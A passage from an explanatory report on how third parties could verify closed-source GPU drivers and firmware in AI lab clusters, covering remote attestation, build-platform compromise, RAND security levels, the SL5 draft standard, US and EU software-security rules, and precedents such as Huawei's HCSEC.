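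| AMI-based BMC firmware | Closed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Impossible without source |
| OpenBMC firmware | Public, except some makers' additions | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Switch software | Varies, often partly closed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Impossible for closed parts |
| NVIDIA Fabric Manager and Base Command Manager | Closed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Impossible without source |
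| Slurm | Public | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

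## Can anyone tell that the checked software is what is running?

A reviewer can compare the driver and firmware files on a lab's disks with public copies, but the servers may have loaded something else. The lab's software inventory can't rule this out, because an intruder who controls a server can make it display the version the lab expects. Remote attestation instead uses a chip in the server to sign a report of the code that the server loaded, and someone outside checks the report.

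### Measured boot and remote attestation

A server starts in stages, each loading the next. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and stores the hash, called a measurement, where later software can't erase it. The first stage is usually in read-only memory inside a chip, so nobody can change it after manufacture.

Many servers keep these measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. Software can't write a chosen value into one of the TPM's measurement registers. It can only submit the hash of the next piece of code *c*, which the TPM combines with the register's current value *r*:

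*r* ← H(*r* ‖ H(*c*)),

where ‖ means joining two strings. The final value depends on every piece of code and on the order in which they ran. Malicious code can add further measurements but can't remove its own, because the previous stage recorded it before it started.

A measured boot doesn't block anything. Secure boot, which many devices use as well, refuses to run code that lacks a valid signature.

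Remote attestation lets somebody outside the machine check the measurements:

1. During manufacture, the maker puts a private key into the hardware and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The machine measures its software as it starts.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once.
4. The hardware signs a report that contains the nonce and the measurements.
5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce. It then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the measurements that a genuine release should produce.

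Without the nonce, an intruder could save a report from before the break-in and present it later. A third party should choose its own nonce, because a report with a nonce chosen by the lab could be old.

The report mainly describes what the machine loaded, so an intruder who later exploits a flaw in a running program may leave every measurement unchanged. Some systems repeat the process to catch machines that have restarted with different software. In the network described in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), each machine must answer a new challenge about every 72 minutes.

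### Following one report from an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have supported attestation since the Hopper generation, as part of their Confidential Computing mode. The company documents the process only in outline. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it on an H100 by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the GPU.

NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU's fuses. As the GPU starts, it combines a fused secret with measurements of its early firmware to derive a second key, which signs the reports. A verifier then checks the GPU as follows:

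1. It collects a chain of five certificates that links the signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It replaces the root with its own copy, so that a compromised driver can't supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
2. It requests a report with a fresh nonce and checks the signature. The report has 64 records for measurements, along with the driver and VBIOS versions. (The VBIOS is firmware stored on the card.)
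3. It uses those versions to download two signed files from NVIDIA's Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. These contain the reference values.
4. It checks NVIDIA's signatures on the files and compares the measurements with the values they allow. If everything matches, the user can let the GPU accept work.

A lab can run this verifier on its own machines or send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which does the comparison and returns a signed result. NVIDIA launched the service for the H100 in July 2023 and added support for Blackwell GPUs in January 2025, according to its release notes. The result lists individual findings, such as whether the nonce matched, whether secure boot was on and whether debugging was enabled on the GPU.

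The signed result is convenient for a third party, but it is NVIDIA's assessment of its own product. A reviewer can instead get the raw evidence from the lab and run the local verifier, whose code is public, though the reference values and revocation responses still come from NVIDIA.

The result also depends on the verifier's settings. Until December 2024, the service passed GPUs running pre-release drivers, even though NVIDIA had put the certificates for those drivers' reference values on hold. The service now accepts such drivers only if the customer asks it to, so a third party should find out whether the lab did ask.

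### What the "driver" measurement leaves out

NVIDIA's attestation results include a driver version and a comparison with driver reference values, but they don't cover the driver in the server's operating system. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that attestation still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified kernel module.

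According to a reply, the driver measurement covers firmware that the kernel driver loads onto the GPU, but "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." NVIDIA's list of measured components is consistent with this. It includes the VBIOS, hardware settings and "driver microcode" that runs on the GPU, but no software that runs on the server's main processor.

The GPU's attestation report doesn't cover the nvidia.ko kernel module, the user-space driver, the CUDA libraries, the containers or the operating system. An intruder could modify any of them to copy the model weights, and the GPU would still produce a valid report. This gap is awkward because the report covers NVIDIA's closed firmware but not the kernel modules, whose source NVIDIA publishes.

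The server's processor can provide evidence about which software is running. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP run a workload in a confidential virtual machine (VM), whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host system can't read it. The processor also signs a measurement of what the VM loaded at launch. Without this signed measurement, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an attacker in control of the host could change the customer's code before loading it, or pass off a different program as the right one.

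The launch measurement usually covers only the first software that the VM loads. The forum user suggested two Linux features, dm-verity and IMA, to include the kernel driver. With dm-verity, the kernel checks every block it reads from a disk against a tree of hashes. If the root of that tree is part of the measured start-up settings, the launch measurement covers the whole disk, including the driver and CUDA. With IMA, the kernel hashes individual files before using them and records the hashes.

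The processor's report and the GPU's report must also be linked. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* puts the GPU's report inside the data that the Intel processor signs. Intel's attestation service can check both reports, but it forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA for verification.

The lab builds the VM's disk image, so it can calculate the expected measurement itself and doesn't need a reference value from a hardware vendor. AMD lets the VM's owner commit to that measurement before launch. A third party with the same files could repeat the calculation. It could also compile NVIDIA's open kernel modules from the published source, add them to the image and calculate the measurement that the server should report. That would link public source code to a running kernel module if the lab compiles its modules reproducibly and runs its work in confidential VMs. A lab that trains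 on ordinary servers could use a TPM to measure how each server starts, but would not get the encrypted memory of a confidential VM.

### Network cards, switches and BMCs

NVIDIA also publishes reference values for much of its network hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the RIM service provides them for the ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network cards and for BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors.

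In April 2025, members of the IETF, an internet standards body, downloaded a manifest for NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 card and found five entries: a format version and four SHA-512 hashes. According to NVIDIA, the hashes are of four stages of firmware that the card loads as it starts. The certificate for signing these manifests is valid for 15 years, so anyone who stole its private key could sign false reference values until NVIDIA noticed and revoked the certificate.

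For the switch trays in its GB200 NVL systems, NVIDIA lists separate security chips that measure the BMC's firmware, the switch chips' firmware, the start-up firmware of the tray's processor and the configuration of a programmable chip. The BMC collects the signed measurements and passes them to the verifier. A tampered BMC could withhold the measurements of its own firmware but shouldn't be able to forge them, because the signing key is in a different chip.

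Measurements cover less of the switch's operating system, NVOS. A TPM measures the bootloaders that start it and some settings. NVIDIA doesn't list the rest of NVOS among the measured components, so a malicious program added there might not change any measurement. If the user doesn't supply a nonce, the management software has the BMC generate one, which would defeat the nonce's purpose for an outside reviewer.

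NVIDIA can publish reference values only for firmware that it releases. A server from another manufacturer may have a BMC that runs the manufacturer's own version of AMI's firmware or OpenBMC. To check that firmware, the reviewer would need a measuring chip in the server and reference values from the server's manufacturer.

### Reference values from the vendor's own build

When attestation works perfectly, it shows that a device is running firmware whose measurements NVIDIA has approved. NVIDIA says its reference values are "generated as part of the Driver and VBIOS builds", so the approval comes from the same process that makes the firmware.

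Suppose an intruder controls the build platform, as happened at SolarWinds, and uses it to alter GPU firmware. For simplicity, suppose also that the measurement is a plain hash. The build platform produces the altered firmware, calculates its hash as the reference value and sends both to be signed. When a lab installs this firmware, the GPU accepts the signature, measures the firmware and reports a hash that matches the reference value in the manifest. Every step of the verification succeeds, and the result is a signed statement that the GPU is in the expected state.

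The same thing happened with the SBOM in the Orrin example, where the component hash was correct for a tampered file. For network products, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the company as both endorser of the devices and provider of the reference values. NVIDIA also makes the hardware that takes the measurements. Gu and colleagues couldn't establish which of two processors inside the GPU produces the report, because an NVIDIA talk named one and its patents pointed to the other. They thought this made no difference to security, since both are inside the part of the GPU that users have to trust anyway, but their difficulty shows how little an outsider can check about the measuring device.

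NVIDIA advertises attestation as proof that a GPU is "running authentic NVIDIA firmware". That is fair if "authentic" means released by NVIDIA. Attestation can detect that an intruder at the lab replaced firmware after delivery, or that a lab hasn't installed a security update it claims to have installed.

Altered firmware made for one lab is harder for an attacker to arrange, because it needs a matching reference value. The attacker could add that value to the public manifest, which can allow several values for one measurement, and hope that nobody asks about it. Or the attacker could take over the RIM service and send a different manifest to that lab alone. The service has enough information to single out a customer. NVIDIA announced that it would require an account key from August 2025, and it collects the IP addresses and device identities of its attestation services' users, which it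 says is for running the services, security and debugging. A third party can easily test for this second attack by downloading the same manifests through its own account and comparing their hashes with those of the lab's copies.

Either of two changes would make the reference values better evidence. NVIDIA could record every manifest in a public transparency log, and verifiers could refuse any manifest that isn't in the log. Or independent rebuilders could compile the firmware from source and calculate the reference values themselves. The table shows the result of comparing a device's report with each kind of reference value. In the last two columns, the attacker controls the vendor's build platform and signing system.

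| Source of the reference values | Someone at the lab swaps the firmware | The attacker sends one lab a special version | The attacker sends everyone a tampered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's signed manifest | Mismatch | Match | Match |
| Vendor's manifest in a monitored log | Mismatch | Match, but with an unexplained public entry | Match |
| Independent rebuild | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch, if the source code is clean |

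Only rebuilding the software from source would expose a SolarWinds-style attack, and this is currently impossible for GPU firmware because its source code is closed. Anyone rebuilding the firmware would also need to know how the GPU turns a firmware file into a measurement. The forum user asked whether the driver measurements could be reproduced without querying a GPU, but didn't get an answer in the reply.

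The transparency log is more realistic in the short term because NVIDIA wouldn't have to disclose any source code. NVIDIA already publishes the manifests, so the extra work would be modest. Rebuilding is feasible today mainly for the open-source parts of the VM image. The lab and the third party can calculate the measurement of those parts without the vendor's help.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

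Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the group of servers that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. When Apple announced PCC in June 2024, it promised to publish the software image of every production build and list each one in a public, append-only log. Apple also said, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), that users' devices would send data only to servers that can attest to running listed software.

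The check runs automatically on the device of the person whose data is at risk. If Apple's servers ran an unlisted build, users' devices should refuse to send them anything. An AI lab could protect its weights in a similar way, using a key server that releases the decryption key only to machines whose measurements are in a public log.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac check that the log is consistent, download the files for each release, run them in a virtual machine and modify them. Apple's design rules for PCC, set out in *Private Cloud Compute*, also forbid staff from having privileged access to running servers, even during a serious outage, or loading additional software onto them. These rules address a weakness of launch measurements, which give little evidence of what an administrator does after launch.

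PCC doesn't rule out a tampered build. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reported that Apple released source code for select components only, so outsiders can't rebuild a complete image. If an intruder altered Apple's build, Apple would list the malicious image and its servers would correctly attest to running it. The malicious code would be in a public file, though, where researchers seeking Apple's bounties might find it. The virtual research environment also differs from a real server, because Apple adapted the start-up process and the kernel, which an attacker might most want to change.

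Apple also designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers. A GPU cluster has firmware from many companies, and each company would have to publish its images and support attestation before a lab could offer the same evidence.

### Forged reports and false alarms

Researchers have broken several of the systems that produce attestation reports. The Hacker News (2025) reported that an attack called TEE.fail extracted cryptographic keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. In some cases these included the secret attestation keys of fully updated machines, which attackers could use to run AI workloads without the protections of NVIDIA's confidential mode. In 2026 a team at ETH Zurich forged AMD reports using software alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, and AMD has issued firmware updates.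 In *DDRop*, published in September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues forged Intel reports with a small device attached to a server's memory. The device costs under $200 and no simple software patch can stop the attack, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Other researchers showed that an attacker can divert a connection from an attested server to a compromised one, because the evidence identifies the software that is running but not where it is running (SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*). Intel and AMD say their products aren't meant to protect against attacks that need physical access, like DDRop. That is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data center's guards, but not for a third party reviewing a lab, because the lab's own staff can reach the machines.

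Untampered hardware can also fail attestation. NVIDIA can repair some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, which changes the hardware measurements. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't account for the change, so a repaired GPU reports a mismatch. NVIDIA lists five affected driver versions and recommends upgrading. Updates can cause mismatches too. The reference values for GB200 switch trays are based on the assumption that the two stored copies of each component's firmware are identical, but they may differ partway through an update.

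False alarms are dangerous if staff learn to dismiss them, because they could then mistake altered firmware for another memory repair. A reviewer who sees a mismatch on a Hopper GPU should first find out which records differ, because a repair should affect the hardware measurements and not the firmware hashes. Upgrading the driver and repeating the test can then confirm that a repair caused the mismatch. But the upgrade also replaces the firmware that the old driver loaded, so the lab should save the failed report and the old driver files first.

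## Who requires this evidence, and what do labs disclose?

Vendors decide how much evidence to supply, unless a customer or a law requires more. NVIDIA, for example, offers SBOMs for its enterprise containers, but searches found none for its driver. Labs could ask for more in their contracts, and governments could require more through purchasing rules or product law. RAND gives the most detailed public advice on what labs should ask for.

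### RAND's five security levels

In its 2024 report on model weights, RAND describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each aimed at the matching category of attacker, OC1 to OC5. A lab at SL4 should be able to stop most OC4 operations, and one at SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most OC5 operations. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table shows what a lab does about vendor software at each level. The last column is an inference about what an outside reviewer could then check.

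| Level | What the lab does about vendor software | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Looks into a program's reputation before using it | That somebody looked |
| SL2 | Has its security team review every new vendor | The review records |
| SL3 | Tracks all installed software, and confirms that suppliers with a route to sensitive material are as secure as the lab | The inventory and the supplier assessments |
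| SL4 | Runs only approved programs, and uses only software that meets SLSA Level 3 | Signed provenance for each artifact |
| SL5 | Uses only software that it wrote itself or that an extremely reliable source developed or recommended | Who wrote or recommended the software |

SL1 and SL2 are about the vendor, not the artifact. SolarWinds had thousands of customers in 2020 and would probably have passed both.

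At SL3 the lab also keeps a "gold image", a read-only, hashed copy of all software that matters to the security of the weights, and frequently compares the running copies with it. This can reveal that somebody replaced a driver after installation. If the driver was already malicious when it arrived, the gold image contains the malicious version and the comparison finds no difference.

SL4 is the first level that calls for evidence about how the vendor built the software. RAND calls this "far from a guarantee" because SLSA's build levels don't cover source code or dependencies. It says the lab has to verify the whole dependency tree separately. RAND wrote this before SLSA added its Source track, so an updated SL4 could reasonably include a source level too.

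If SL4 is read literally, no lab could use public evidence to show that a cluster with NVIDIA's driver meets it, because NVIDIA doesn't appear to publish provenance for the driver. NVIDIA may share more with large customers privately. SL4 also calls for an audit of the source code in all hardware, and RAND singles out GPUs and network cards as a particularly large gap. RAND also doesn't expect popular machine-learning platforms to pass a strict security review, because they have so many dependencies.

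RAND's SL5 largely replaces evidence with trust in a reliable source, such as the national security community. That may be good advice for a lab, but a reviewer would learn only whom the lab trusts. RAND says no one can currently reach SL5 and that doing so will probably require government help.

RAND says the levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A reviewer can use them as a checklist, but a lab that falls short of SL4 hasn't broken any rule. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

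### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, is trying to turn the highest security level, SL5, into a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft, published in March. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. Its supply-chain measures are mainly about hardware and about training data that could carry an attack. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a working group on software security, so later drafts may cover vendor software in more detail.

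Some of the draft's controls do apply to it. Systems that handle the weights sit in isolated "Weight Enclaves", where only tested and signed code may run. The AI chips there must accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even if an intruder controls the server. The lab tests a sample of chips before accepting them, partly to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware. Like NVIDIA's existing firmware checks, these controls should stop an intruder at the lab but not one who controls the manufacturer's build platform.

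The draft also includes requirements that a dominant supplier might refuse. A lab would have to screen outside developers who work on critical components and pass its security requirements down to the supplier's own suppliers. If the lab counted the GPU driver as a critical component, it would need NVIDIA to say who works on the driver. Where the supply-chain risk is unacceptable, Thiergart and colleagues recommend custom development, with the lab keeping the source code, build scripts and tests. An outside rebuilder would need most of these materials, so custom components could be much easier to verify than bought ones.

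Both documents rely heavily on containment, which works even if nobody knows whether the vendor's software has been tampered with. At SL4, RAND proposes that hardware limit the total data leaving the protected systems to a small share of the weights' size, for instance 5% a year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year. A malicious driver could still read the weights, but it would take about 20 years to send them all out, or perhaps a few years if it could compress them well. The SL5 draft has a similar physical limit on bandwidth.

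Containment is probably the more dependable protection for the weights, given how little evidence exists for GPU firmware. It protects smaller secrets much less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation or a single screen can reveal some research ideas, and a malicious driver could send that much data without coming near the limit. Containment also doesn't stop tampered software from sabotaging a training run.

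### What labs say about vendor software

In their public policies, labs describe controls on their own systems more than evidence from vendors. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed software inventories, supply-chain security, artifact integrity and binary authorization (letting only approved programs run) among the measures Anthropic expected to use for more dangerous models. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework included security reviews of the company's most sensitive dependencies. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND security levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities. Labs revise these policies often, so the current wording may differ.

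Binary authorization can show that a cluster runs only programs the lab has approved, but not why the lab approved NVIDIA's driver. The lab might have checked provenance, compared hashes with other customers' copies, or verified only NVIDIA's signature. Only the first two would give a reviewer evidence beyond the signature.

Google has published more than most labs about its internal methods. Its *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* covers SLSA, Binary Authorization for Borg (the internal system that SLSA grew out of), and provenance for models and data. Google can apply these methods thoroughly to software it builds itself, but they don't give it the same evidence about another company's closed-source driver.

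The Google DeepMind framework comes closest to a commitment on vendor software, but only indirectly. It recommended protection generally in line with SL4 for models that could automate AI research, and RAND's SL4 includes SLSA Level 3 for all software. Read strictly, the recommendation might require Google DeepMind to get provenance from every vendor, but "generally in line" allows other ways to reach the same security, and RAND encourages labs to adapt the list.

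None of these three policies named the vendors whose software came with SBOMs or provenance, or reported how often a check failed. This isn't evidence that the labs don't check, because such details could help an attacker choose a supplier to break into, and RAND's SL4 recommendations include treating details of weight security as sensitive. A lab could still publish totals without naming vendors, such as how many vendor artifacts in its clusters have provenance it has verified.

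The labs are at least aware of the recommendations. RAND interviewed 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The SL5 draft thanks security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but says contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

### The end of the US attestation requirement

For a few years, the US government set a single requirement for software vendors across all federal agencies. In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-22-18, which said that before using a vendor's software, an agency had to obtain the vendor's statement that it followed NIST's guidance on secure development. This kind of attestation is a company's written promise, unlike the signed attestations and hardware reports discussed earlier. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*, the standard form for these statements was a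 response to SolarWinds and some smaller attacks.

The secure software attestation requirement covered firmware, operating systems, applications and cloud software, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). If a vendor couldn't attest, the agency had to ask OMB for an extension to keep using the product.

The statements were weak evidence against tampering. Vendors confirmed on the form that they secured their build environments and kept provenance as far as feasible, but they didn't have to hand the provenance over. A vendor could have signed in good faith without knowing that an intruder was on its build platform.

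OMB ended the requirement on 23 January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. OMB's director, Russell Vought (2026), called the old processes "unproven and burdensome" and said they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also said they kept agencies from developing requirements that suited their needs and neglected insecure hardware.

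Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may keep using the form, and may require vendors by contract to supply a current SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, Vought says the contract should ask for an SBOM of the live production environment. This is useful because an SBOM of a test system could omit software that handles customers' data. The memorandum refers agencies to CISA's draft list of SBOM elements. CISA has since completed the list and states that the list creates no new requirements.

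SAFECode, an industry association that promotes secure software development, disagreed that the requirement was a burden. It argued that any company with a mature security program would already meet NIST's guidance and have the records to prove it, and that the form required only a statement. It did complain that the form covered only some of NIST's recommended practices. It also valued having one set of requirements for the whole government. If each agency writes its own, vendors will have to prepare a different package for each, and agencies will have to use scarce experts to design the requirements.

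SAFECode's view deserves some weight because software companies had to do the work, although a small vendor may have found it harder than SAFECode suggests. Vought has a point that the form was unproven, but M-26-05 doesn't replace it with better evidence. It lets each agency decide whether to ask for any, which Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) calls a move to a decentralized approach. It also doesn't define "software", and Inside Government Contracts says it is unclear whether the word still has its earlier broad meaning, which included firmware.

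The direct effect on frontier labs is small, because the rule applied to what agencies used, not what private companies bought. The indirect effect could be larger, because NVIDIA sells to both the government and labs, and a government-wide form could have become stricter over time, for example by asking vendors to deliver their provenance instead of just keeping it.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

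The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements" to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, according to CISA's summary. The Act came into force in December 2024. As adopted, it required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and to meet its main obligations, including the SBOM, from 11 December 2027.

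The Act defines these products as hardware or software whose expected use involves a connection to a device or network, including components sold separately. GPUs, network cards, and their firmware and drivers seem to fit this definition if a company sells them in the EU. Products on the market before December 2027 are mostly exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, so many GPUs now in data centers may never need an SBOM.

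Google's and Amazon's accelerators could fall partly or wholly outside the Act, which applies to products that a company places on the EU market. A cloud company that makes chips for its own data centers and only rents out computing time on them may not be doing that.

The SBOM may also be less detailed than a reviewer would like. The Act requires it to cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, while CISA's elements call for components at every depth. A GPU driver's SBOM that lists only top-level dependencies could omit a library inside another library.

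A third party reviewing a lab has no right to see the SBOM. The manufacturer must give it to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, if the authority makes a reasoned request and needs it to check compliance. The manufacturer may share it with customers but doesn't have to publish it.

Even so, the Act could help a lab outside Europe. If NVIDIA sells the same driver in the EU and the US, it will have to prepare an SBOM for the EU anyway, and an American lab could ask for a copy. As in the Orrin example, the SBOM would help a reviewer mainly with the third-party components.

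### AI laws and the EU code of practice

Laws about AI mostly regulate the developer and don't mention its suppliers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show compliance. Its security measures mainly protect weights, limit access to them and guard against insiders. They include confidential computing with attested hardware, which would produce some evidence about firmware, but they don't appear to require SBOMs or build provenance from vendors.

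The code could still affect suppliers. Developers who sign it must state which attackers their security should stop and then choose suitable measures. A developer that names attackers who could compromise a GPU vendor should address that threat, but it might do so through containment rather than evidence from the vendor.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, takes a similar approach. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against theft and unauthorized changes. The law doesn't specify what they should require from vendors of software such as drivers.

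State laws that require outside audits will matter here only if the auditor's task extends to suppliers. Suppose a law has the auditor test whether a developer follows its own published framework. If the developer has committed to using only software with verified provenance, the auditor can ask for the provenance of the GPU driver. If it has committed only to "appropriate supply-chain security", it could satisfy the auditor with a questionnaire that NVIDIA filled in. The audit would also bind only the developer, so the auditor might be unable to see records that NVIDIA did not share.

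### Who could demand more from NVIDIA

A lab's bargaining power with NVIDIA depends first on whether it is NVIDIA's customer. Many labs rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which buy the servers and negotiate the contracts. Such a lab would have to persuade the cloud company to ask NVIDIA for evidence and pass it on. The largest cloud companies buy far more GPUs than most labs do, so they are in a better position to insist on it.

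Labs have alternatives to NVIDIA. Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's chips, and in October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy a large quantity of AMD's GPUs. But moving work to another chip is expensive because engineers have to adapt and retune their software, so a lab is unlikely to move a major training run just to get an SBOM. The new chip would also have closed firmware, though a lab that moved to AMD could inspect more of the driver and libraries.

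Thiergart and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend using several suppliers for critical components where feasible, and other protective measures where the market doesn't allow that. This is realistic, but it means a lab could follow the standard without obtaining any new evidence from NVIDIA.

Hardware security features take years to develop, and the draft urges labs to approach chip makers before they finish a design, while labs can still influence it. A lab that wants the GPU itself to measure more of its software should therefore ask now. Evidence about software is easier to add later. NVIDIA could publish signed provenance or an SBOM with its next driver release without changing any chip.

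NVIDIA has already provided this evidence for AI Cluster Runtime and NVSentinel, so cost and technical difficulty are probably not the main obstacles for the GPU Operator or the driver package. A request from a large customer might lead NVIDIA to prioritize the missing evidence. Access to the driver and firmware source code is a much bigger request, because it would expose NVIDIA's trade secrets.

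Competition between labs may not lead them to request this evidence from vendors. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that market forces won't solve AI security alone, even though AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. Labs also have less reason to bargain for better provenance from a vendor because their competitors receive the same driver and benefit without having asked for anything.

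Joint demands would reduce this problem. The SL5 Task Force already brings together decision-makers from labs, data-center operators, chip providers and governments. Its members could agree on standard contract terms, perhaps beginning with provenance, SBOMs and a public log of driver hashes. NVIDIA could then satisfy many buyers by meeting a single request.

US agencies that buy GPU clusters, such as the Department of Energy, can still require an SBOM under M-26-05 and could also ask for provenance. Without a common requirement, each agency has to negotiate its own terms, and a small agency has little chance of changing how NVIDIA releases its driver.

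## How could a third party verify closed-source vendor software?

Outsiders can't rebuild a closed-source driver, so SLSA's guidance for such software focuses on how credible the vendor's claims are. A rebuild would be better evidence, and SLSA describes two ways to arrange one. The vendor could give its source code to several independent rebuilders, which SLSA calls "unacceptable in many cases", or run several separate rebuilders itself, which SLSA calls "likely prohibitively expensive". SolarWinds has since set up parallel builds, so the cost isn't prohibitive for every vendor, but outsiders still have to trust the company's report of the results.

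A third party could also audit the vendor's build platform, inspect the source code and supervise a rebuild, or rely on outside rebuilders who have signed confidentiality agreements. It could ask the vendor to build the software inside hardware that signs a record of the build. If the vendor refuses all of these, the third party can still analyze the shipped file.

### Auditing the build platform

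Under SLSA's guiding principles, a security engineer examines a build platform once and decides which build level it meets. Software can then automatically check the platform's signature on each release. The audit work doesn't grow with the number of releases, which suits vendors that release often. The engineer also doesn't have to read the vendor's source code, so the vendor reveals fewer secrets.

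An audit describes the platform only at the time of the visit. SUNSPOT was probably on SolarWinds' build server only from February to June 2020, so an auditor who visited in January or July would not have found it.

Continuous records would help. SLSA may add a track for how companies operate their build platforms, and early ideas for the track include logging all physical and remote access to the machines. An intruder with administrator rights might edit such logs, so the vendor should send the auditor a copy of each log entry as it is recorded.

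### Inspecting source code at the Huawei center

The closest precedent for inspecting a vendor's private source code comes from telecommunications. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), where specialists examined its products for the British government. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) states that the center belongs to Huawei's British subsidiary. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, set the technical goals, and a government-led board published reports on the center's work.

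The specialists could read code that Huawei normally kept private, but their findings applied to British networks only if the equipment there ran software built from that code. The NCSC wanted the center to build products from the source it held and routinely show that the resulting binaries were equivalent to the installed ones. According to the board's report, as quoted by Commsrisk, this check should cover the product versions deployed in the UK.

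For years the center could not do this because Huawei could not "repeatably build a product to a consistent binary" (earlier board reports, quoted in Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*). Huawei also had too little control over security-critical third-party software in its products, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. In 2018 the board said it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks to its national security.

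The 2019 report was harsher. It described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering but did not attribute them to Chinese state interference, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). Dark Reading's *UK Watchdog Criticizes Huawei for Lax Software Security, Development* (2019) reports that Huawei's programmers used unsafe functions and suppressed warnings from security tools, and that the build process was unmanageable.

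In 2020 the board said it had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its plan to fix the underlying problems, according to Converge Digest's *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation*. In its next report (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2021), the board noted progress on matching binaries to source during 2020 but no overall improvement in quality. The government had already ordered Huawei's equipment out of British 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because US sanctions had disrupted Huawei's chip supply.

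The British center that inspected Huawei's source code had official backing and about ten years, yet it still struggled to show that the code it inspected matched the software operators ran. Its specialists could therefore find flaws in the source but could not rule out code added during the build. A GPU vendor with better-managed builds might solve this much sooner. Huawei also had a strong reason to cooperate because it wanted to keep selling to British operators, whereas an AI lab has less influence over NVIDIA.

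Infrequent inspection is another difficulty. According to Computing, HCSEC aimed to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. A vendor that released a driver every month would issue 24 versions in that time.

Inspectors also need to control the machine that runs the rebuild. If they only watched a build on the vendor's own server, an implant like SUNSPOT could add malicious code without their noticing.

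### Firmware reviews under OCP S.A.F.E.

A newer program, the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.), arranges similar inspections for data-center hardware. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares hardware designs, published it in 2023. Vendors hire a reviewer from an approved list, and many customers can use the result. OCP wanted to reduce the cost and duplication of reviews, according to Dark Reading's *OCP Launches SAFE to Standardize Firmware Audits*.

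Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe how a review works at NCC Group, one of the approved reviewers:

1. The vendor supplies design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers. The reviewer writes or checks a threat model, which sets out the attacks to consider.
2. The reviewer looks for vulnerabilities in each component, including in its source code. Broader reviews also cover how components interact, and the broadest include physical attacks.
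3. The vendor receives a detailed report, fixes the problems and asks for a retest.
4. If the vendor requests it, the reviewer prepares a short report for publication.

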